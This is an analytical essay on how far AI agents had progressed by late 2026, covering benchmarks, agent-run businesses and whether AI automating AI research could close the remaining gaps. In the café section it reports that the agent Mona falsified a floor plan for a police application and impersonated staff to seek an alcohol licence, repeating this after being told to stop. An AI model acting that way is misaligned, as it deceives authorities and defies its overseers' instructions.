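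By July 2026, the faults in agents' work had become harder to spot. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a client who wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model itself was malformed.

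An AI judge can easily miss that sort of fault, because finding it requires opening the model in design software. The AI judge that the Center built passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

Better equipment probably accounts for some of the rise between October and July. The July agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

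The best agent's odds of success were 1 to 39 in October 2025 and about 7 to 10 in November 2026, a 27-fold increase, or a doubling every 2.7 months. If the odds kept doubling at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% in about September 2027, within the window Amodei gave at Davos. But this trend depends heavily on one model. Using Opus 5.5's 21.3% as the latest score instead moves the date to mid-2028, after the window closes. The projects that agents still fail may also be harder than the ones they can complete.

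Even an agent that scored 100% would not have been tested on all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, jobs that depend on a team, such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear. But they also left out back-end programming, which agents do well, because it was awkward to judge on their platform.

### Weeks of office files

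Office workers often have to piece an assignment together from emails, meetings and old documents, whereas freelancers usually get a brief that tells them what to make. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Briefcase to imitate this kind of office work. Its 91 tasks come from four projects, each several weeks long, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent must produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation, using facts scattered across nearly 2,000 files. Those files contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of them contradict each other.

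Wiblin described the test as a full month of work, which slightly overstates it. The agent does each task in a separate run, without seeing what it submitted for earlier ones. So the test measures whether an agent can find what it needs in a month's worth of files, but not whether it can manage a project for a month.

When the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted unusable work. Stronger models more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one buried in the files. They passed about 55% of the checks that depended on the instructions alone, but only about 40% of those requiring five or more files.

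A tax case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how this kind of mistake can cost a client money. The client had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Missing that deadline could be expensive if the sale fell through and she had to start again. A good accountant would have warned her about it even though she hadn't asked.

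The 3% figure makes agents look worse than they are, because a single missed requirement counts as failure. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements. An agent that meets each one 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time, while one that meets each 97% of the time will complete it 54% of the time. An agent can therefore improve for a long time with little change in its all-or-nothing score before the score rises quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar gap when it tested agents on routine work in business software. Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed 51% of the tasks.

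Fable 5 met 56% of AA-Briefcase's individual requirements in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Fable 5.2 met 66% in November, but on a revised version of the test, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks models against one another and doesn't update the 3% figure. The test has no human score, so it is unclear how many tasks an experienced consultant would complete without missing anything.

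Using office software is no longer the main obstacle for agents. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the top models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. This suggests that, at least for routine work with clear instructions, agents have largely overcome the weakness METR found in 2025 on tasks that involve looking at a screen.

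### A simulated business

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a small but complete job. Its creator, Andon Labs, is a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It must deal with late deliveries, customers who want refunds, and suppliers who try to take advantage of it. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

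Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 in July 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. If the models' earnings keep growing tenfold a year, they would pass that figure around spring 2027.

However, the $63,000 was calculated rather than earned by a player. It assumes that the player sells the most profitable products and talks suppliers down to half price. In the original, simpler version of the game, the human baseline was $844, according to IntuitionLabs, and the best models of 2025 earned several times as much. The models may therefore already be ahead of an ordinary player while still far behind an excellent one.

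The score also depends on how ruthlessly the agent plays. Some recent models earned less than their predecessors because the game rewards cutthroat tactics and their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. But Wiblin also describes a real weakness, which is that the models rarely stop to work out what would make the most money, as any sensible human player would.

### The AI Village

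The AI Village gives agents real-world projects, such as raising money for charity, organising an event or cleaning up a park. Wiblin reports that over one to two years, its agents raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise and attracted 98 newsletter subscribers. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment and got 23 people to come to an event in a San Francisco park.

Wiblin thought this a thin record, which seems right. The models have become more capable, though. Early on, they forgot what they were doing and lost track of their situation, and people had to step in. By mid-2026 their main fault was spending too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans. No one can quantify this progress, because the models, the projects and the technical setup all changed during that time.

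### A café and a shop

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. In mid-2025, it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop and lost money at first. The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, revised instructions and more tools. Anthropic reported that the agent had become much better at ordinary, good-faith dealings with customers, although no one had trained it specifically to run a shop.

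In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude, and the café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Both agents determined that they needed human staff, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired some of them, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

Mona found suppliers of electricity and broadband, dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and managed two baristas over Slack. Most days it ordered the coffee and food on time, but sometimes it missed the deadline and the café had nothing to sell. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches instead of fresh ones. The baristas display such purchases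 on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

Other mistakes were more serious. Mona invented a floor plan when it applied to the police for outdoor seating. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A human manager who did that would probably be fired, even if sales were good.

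The café had sold over $5,700 of food and drink by sometime in May, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. By early July the total was $10,378, or roughly $150 a day since opening, and the café had to pay two baristas. Its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though UNB puts the starting budget at more than $21,000. Much of the early spending was on setup, so the drop overstates the café's running losses.

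The San Francisco shop's funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mainly because of the rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well, with some trouble over scheduling. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and offered the spares for sale. Its bigger weakness was strategy, as it did almost no planning about what sort of business the shop should be, and the shop sold an odd mixture of goods.

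Neither business appears to have published accounts since July. If the shop kept losing $10,000 a month, it would run out of money around January 2027.

The café has no human-run counterpart with the same budget and location, although Andon Labs calls it a "controlled experiment", according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Many new cafés run by people also fail, so two months of losses are weak evidence of how Mona compares with a human beginner. The eggs and the false applications are stronger evidence, because few human managers would make those mistakes. Both businesses also opened before the strongest models of late 2026 came out.

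### Is the gap closing?

In July, Wiblin regretted that no existing test could show whether agents were improving faster at messy work or at clean, well-specified work. Scores on the two kinds of work have no common unit. A rise from 2% to 4% on one test could be a bigger or smaller achievement than a rise from 80% to 90% on another, depending on how hard the additional tasks are.

Task length doesn't work as a common unit either. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly. Models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR put the best time horizons at 16 hours or more in mid-2026. If length determined difficulty, a model with that horizon would complete more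 than half of the Remote Labor Index projects, since half take less than 11.5 hours, but Fable 5 completed 16%.

GDPval is a better point of comparison because it also measures a model's work against a professional's. The best model won or tied nearly half of GDPval's comparisons in September 2025, and the best agent came close to that level on whole freelance projects in November 2026. By this measure, AI performance on projects is a little over a year behind its performance on tasks. The odds of success have doubled about every two and a half months on both tests, so the lag seems to be holding steady. But if GDPval's newer AI graders are as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, progress on GDPval was slower than it looks and the lag is shrinking.

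Freelance projects are only partly open-ended, however, because the brief sets out what the client wants, even if the results are hard to judge. Progress seems slower when the agent has to discover that for itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives figures for both that model and Fable 5.1, which came out about two months earlier. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%, while the share of AA-Briefcase requirements met rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%.

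Better image understanding may explain much of the difference. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve design, video or 3D models, and earlier agents often failed because they couldn't see the flaws in their own work. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. It still has trouble with complicated images, and met 57% of the harder requirements on 200 tasks involving material such as engineering drawings and medical scans, according to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026).

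Agents are therefore catching up quickly on work with a full brief, even when a computer can't check the result. There is much less evidence that they are catching up on work where they must decide what needs doing, and the best of it, from the café and the shop, is five months old.

### What a low score means

A model with a low score might do better with different tools, different instructions or more time. The agents on the Remote Labor Index improved partly because the researchers gave them better software and a critic. AI companies have also put more effort into coding than into shopkeeping, so some of the weakness may come from a lack of training rather than a limit of the technology. A score of 3% today could be far higher within a year, as has already happened on the Remote Labor Index.

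But an employer has to judge an agent by what it reliably does now. Suppose a client pays for an AI attempt at every project and hires a freelancer whenever the attempt fails. At a success rate of 41.3%, this saves money only if each attempt costs less than 41.3% of the freelancer's price. For the median project on the Remote Labor Index, that limit is $83. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project.

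Someone also has to check the work. The judges in the original study took about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the agent's version with the freelancer's. A client who has only the agent's version might need much longer to notice that the picture of the bathroom doesn't match the 3D model.

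## Could AI that does AI research close the gap?

AI agents are still weak at work that nobody has specified for them, yet the shortest forecasts have AI surpassing people at nearly everything within a year or two. Those forecasts don't assume that lab employees will fix each weakness in turn. They assume that AI will take over AI research, speed it up, and so produce systems that can do the rest. The argument has six steps:

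1. AI takes over most of the coding at a frontier lab.
2. The lab's engineers and researchers therefore get much more done.
3. AI also learns to judge which experiments to run and what the results mean.
4. AI then improves faster, even though experiments still need scarce compute.
5. Better AI speeds up the research again, by enough to keep the acceleration going.
6. The resulting systems soon match people at everything else.

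This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. There is good evidence that AI already does most of the coding, but very little evidence about whether the gains would spread to other kinds of work.

### Who writes the code?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The true share is probably higher, because other software generated some of the remaining lines. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

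Claude also got better at engineering problems with no clear specification. In May it succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended ones, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although another copy of Claude graded the results.

OpenAI used a different measure, based on how long agents run. In September 2026 it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This doesn't show that research was moving three times faster. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and many of those hours run in parallel. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug and keeps one answer, the time of all four counts. The figure could also understate what agents contribute, because an agent may finish in an hour what would take a person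 an afternoon.

The agents also need supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated research intern. But it doesn't claim that research is going three times as fast, and it expects the overall pace to lag behind such figures.

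### Do researchers get more done?

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to estimate a similar figure for their output. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

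METR (2026) gives good reasons to discount such surveys. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

METR has tried to measure uplift directly by comparing how long developers take with and without AI. Its experiments found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. But METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound, because developers who expected AI to help a lot tended to avoid the study or keep their most suitable tasks out of it. The experiments also came before Mythos Preview.

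| Evidence | Date | Uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of heavy Claude Code users at Anthropic | September 2025 | 1.25 | Unclear |
| METR's experiments | Published February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 | Too low |
| Survey of Anthropic's research teams | March 2026 | 4 | Too high |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | August 2026 | 2 | A judgement based partly on the figures above |

Part of the gap comes from what people count as output. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone for that work, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

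Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what the eightfold rise in code implies. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every piece of work still needed the same mix of code and other effort, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now write far more code for each finished piece of work. Some of the extra code probably tests ideas they would once have skipped, and some of it matters little. Redwood Research had guessed, for the same reason, that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

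### When could AI take over the coding completely?

The AI Futures Project has a simple model for this. It takes uplift minus one, which is the part of an engineer's speed that comes from AI, and assumes that this doubles at a fixed rate. When uplift reaches 20, the lab has an Automated Coder, which is worth more to it than its human software engineers. If *u* is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time in months, then:

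months to wait = *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The amount to be doubled is then 1, and reaching 19 takes 4.2 doublings. The second row uses 4, from Anthropic's survey, and the third uses 1.2, the top of METR's range.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
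| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | About mid-2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |

Only the middle row gives a date before January 2028, when Amodei's Davos window closes. The uplift chosen as the endpoint affects the date less than the starting point does. The group's full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 rather than 20, and using that figure would delay Kokotajlo's date by only three or four months.

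The doubling time is the weakest input. It comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 therefore doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. But the surveys covered different groups of people, and the first result was so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the number of doublings. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5, there were only 2.6 doublings.

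Anthropic's staff gave the answer of 4 in March, not August. Counting from March, the fastest version puts the Automated Coder at the end of December 2026. This is another reason that version looks doubtful, since agents that recently needed help with most half-day tasks are unlikely to be that close to replacing software engineers.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI could write all of a lab's code and still need people to choose problems worth solving, design experiments and interpret the results. Researchers call this ability "research taste".

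Anthropic tested part of this with 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's proposals better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier.

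However, Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. With those two success rates, a model making every decision would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The test suggests AI would be useful for catching mistakes, but not that it should run the project.

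*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a harder and more independent test, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The models could only describe experiments and read the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI training chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and the models competed against the best human attempt.

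The main score is the expert's chip time divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same result. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

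But the quality of the models' *final* results, regardless of how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching the results a good researcher would get, but they don't get much further. A supervisor would also notice that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

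None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. This makes the result weaker evidence against AI than it may seem. The problems may have rewarded combining known methods skilfully, as much of AI research does.

Real research also lacks TasteVal's quick and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison always had the score. Most importantly, TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model would have chosen a good one.

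Agents can already complete some projects from start to finish when people choose the problem. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had written the scoring rules.

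### How much does faster research speed up AI?

Greenblatt estimates that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by about 70%, which shows how much the rest of research could limit the gain. One way to interpret this estimate is with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *f* of a process becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) times faster. If making engineering ten times faster makes the whole process 1.7 times faster, engineering accounts for about 46% of it. On that reading, even instant engineering would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.8, and Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 would give a factor of 1.3.

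Much of the remaining time goes on experiments, which need compute as well as people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product. OpenAI's own figures suggest that its researchers want to run more experiments than they have chips for. When new security rules in August cut the chips going to one class of models by 59% within a week, about 85% of the freed chips went to other models.

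People who expect a larger effect have three replies. One is that engineering matters more than Greenblatt's figure implies. Anthropic, like Clark, argues that AI advances mainly through routine engineering, which Claude does well. On this view, AI would greatly speed up AI progress even if it never developed good research taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting direction.

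Better research taste could also help a lab get more results from the compute it already has. If a model needs less than half the chip time to reach a given result, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, the lab can get more than twice as many results from the same chips. The comparison isn't exact, since TasteVal ran one experiment at a time on one chip, while labs run many at once on thousands. But it suggests that research can speed up even if the number of chips stays fixed.

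The third reply is that the speedup has already happened. After METR's November report on Anthropic's doubled pace, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt expected the same speedup from engineers working ten times faster, but none of the surveys or experiments shows engineers speeding up by nearly that much. So either AI is helping with much more than engineering, engineering matters more than Greenblatt thought, or METR's estimate is too high.

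METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping its competitors.

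The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thought the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

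Another reason for caution is that progress has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on the public index almost doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Few people would credit that to AI doing AI research, so a doubling can have other causes. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's report suggests that this was too cautious for Anthropic by the autumn. Even a 1.3-fold speedup, the bottom of METR's plausible range, would fit four years of progress into about three.

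### Would the acceleration keep going?

A lab that doubles its pace once will reach any given point in half the time, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. Cotra has pointed out that if the recent acceleration did compound in this way, simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against compounding. In fields from farming to computer chips, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues describe the contest between the two forces with elasticities, which show by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress in AI algorithms feeds itself if:

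*s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1

Here *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *r* is the effect of more capable AI on that discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities. The harder new ideas become to find, the lower *s* is. With illustrative values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total, *s* + *rc*, is 0.8, and progress slows down unless the lab keeps adding people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, *r* rises to 1.6, the total becomes 1.2, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips. Automating all the research doesn't guarantee this acceleration, because a lab run entirely by AI could still run short of good ideas.

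Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with real data. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, the pace the AI Futures Project assumed in August, a 9% gain per point makes research almost four times as productive after a year, while the 15% threshold requires more than eight times. The 9% estimate could easily be too high because it relies on the same sort of reports of how much AI helps engineers as the forecasts do, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been growing.

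Jaffe and Sherburn's 9% leaves out improvements in research taste. When they added these, a lab whose research was fully automated passed the threshold across most of the plausible range. If a third of its research budget still went to people, it passed only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Whether a lab can automate the work of its last few human researchers may therefore matter a great deal.

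Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's main model, using Kokotajlo's August settings. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes AI will get better at choosing problems as quickly as it has at designing experiments, and TasteVal didn't measure that.

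A loop could also start and then stop if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Anthropic reports fast progress on one part of the work, making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup less than a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups in real training, since they depend on how inefficient the program was to begin with.

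So far, the gains come mainly from AI helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the November report, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". That fits a strong speedup with people still involved better than the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Would everything else follow?

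Anthropic expects the skills of AI that can do AI research to transfer to the rest of science, and thinks robotics might quickly follow. Some evidence supports this. Training aimed largely at coding and mathematics has coincided with gains in forecasting and office work, and Claude got better at dealing with a shop's customers without specific training for the job. An automated lab could also focus on whatever its models did worst.

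Cunningham and colleagues describe how the transfer could fail. They separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that the wider economy needs, and the loop can run if only the narrow ones improve. A lab could therefore have superhuman AI researchers that keep finding better training methods, while its models stay mediocre at managing a building site because nobody has recorded enough of what good site managers do. Tadepalli's objection to the November forecasts is similar.

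There is little evidence on which way it would go. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 also improved on 5.1 far more in freelance projects than in AA-Briefcase's office files. Two models released a couple of months apart can't settle the question, but faster progress at the lab doesn't speed up every ability equally. Some knowledge also takes time to collect. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

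Whether Amodei's forecast can come true on time depends largely on the length of this last stage. Greenblatt expected AI to reach TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, about 1.75 years after it began contributing more to AI research than all the human researchers. On that estimate, AI would have had to overtake the human researchers by about April 2026 to reach TED-AI by January 2028, but METR found in October that it was still mainly assisting them. "Better than almost all humans at almost everything" is a somewhat lower bar than TED-AI, so AI could reach it sooner. But if AI took over AI research in mid-2027, as some of the most bullish forecasters now expect, it would have about seven months to master nearly everything else.

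## Which abilities might still be missing?

Seven months might be enough if today's models already have at least a weak form of every ability the remaining work requires, but it would almost certainly be too short if they lack one that nobody knows how to train. Sceptics and some lab leaders have named several abilities that may be missing, from learning on the job to physical skill. But AI agents improved sharply in late 2025 while most of these problems were unsolved, so a missing ability may hold AI back less than critics expect.

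### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Much of the recent progress in coding comes from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If 8 of 100 attempts at repairing a program pass its tests, the model learns from those 8 and can move on to harder repairs. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a lab can run millions of them.

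The method suits coding and mathematics because a computer can quickly run a test or check a proof. A manager who decides to enter a new market may wait years for the result, can't be sure that the decision caused it, and can't try the same decision 100 times. Wiblin adds that the labs have commercial reasons to focus on coding, since programmers are expensive and AI that codes well speeds up the labs' own research. AI's lead in coding therefore partly reflects where the labs have put their effort.

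In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Amodei compared this training with the early history of language models. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a wide range of web pages and picked up skills that nobody had trained it in. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei expects practice on a wide enough range of tasks to have the same effect, and said he already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. His one remaining doubt was about work such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If he is wrong about generalization, he expects AI to master everything checkable and only part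 of the rest.

Patel thinks the labs' own behaviour casts doubt on this. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills by themselves. In the interview, Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said its goal is for models to generalise from broad practice, not to teach them every possible skill.

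The public evidence doesn't establish whether training on code and mathematics also improves other abilities. Models have improved at office work and forecasting while the labs concentrated on code and mathematics, but the labs also train models directly on office tasks and on human ratings. To separate the two causes, a lab could take two copies of a model, train only one of them further on coding, and compare them on work that no program can grade. Wiblin suspects that the labs know more from their own experiments, but by July he had seen nothing published.

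More practice at coding improves everything at once if gains in one skill carry over strongly to others. If they carry over weakly, a lab can still make practice material for one occupation after another, but that would be hard to finish by January 2028.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that people are useful more because they improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence, and that models lack this ability. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy his transcripts and pick out good clips. He rated their work five out of ten, and his feedback did not make them improve as his human editors had.

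A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. In people, a part of the brain called the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones. Language models have no equivalent, and training one on each new experience can damage what it already knew.

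An agent can therefore retain experience only outside its weights, mostly as text that it rereads later. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Notes also leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he and the agent had worked out together, because the agent's summary had omitted the reason for it.

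Amodei replied that text may be enough. He likened what models learn from the text in front of them to what people learn on the job, though weaker and shorter-lived. Models can read about a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours at 250 words a minute. Six months in a full-time job is about 1,000 hours, 20 times as long, but Amodei considers getting models to handle longer texts an engineering problem. He also said that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code. Patel answered that code is a special case because it is its own written record, whereas an editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't written down anywhere. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the same question, compares the optimistic view to building aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

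Several tests from 2026 measure how much agents learn this way. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden rules that often defy common sense. In one game, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Each player had five or ten attempts at a game.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Change from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
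| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with full records of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, with no memory of them | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The last two rows show that the improvement came from retained experience, since the same model didn't improve without it. The best models improved about as much as the best human. Summaries sometimes hurt performance, as Patel would expect. After one failed attempt to combine ingredients, an agent wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, full records worked better than every method of summarising them, but with Opus 5, two of those methods worked better.

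Patel also complained that users can't give a model useful high-level feedback. *Learning on the Job* (2026) suggests that they can to some extent. An agent built on Mistral Large, well below the frontier, raised its success rate from 6.4% to 10.3% by using its own experience, and to 17% with instruction from people. But instruction made it less reliable on tasks it had already solved. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), eight models gained 5.6% on average from reusing their own feedback, and 11.1% when the feedback included whether they were right. Stronger models gained more, which supports Amodei's view that this kind of learning will improve as models do.

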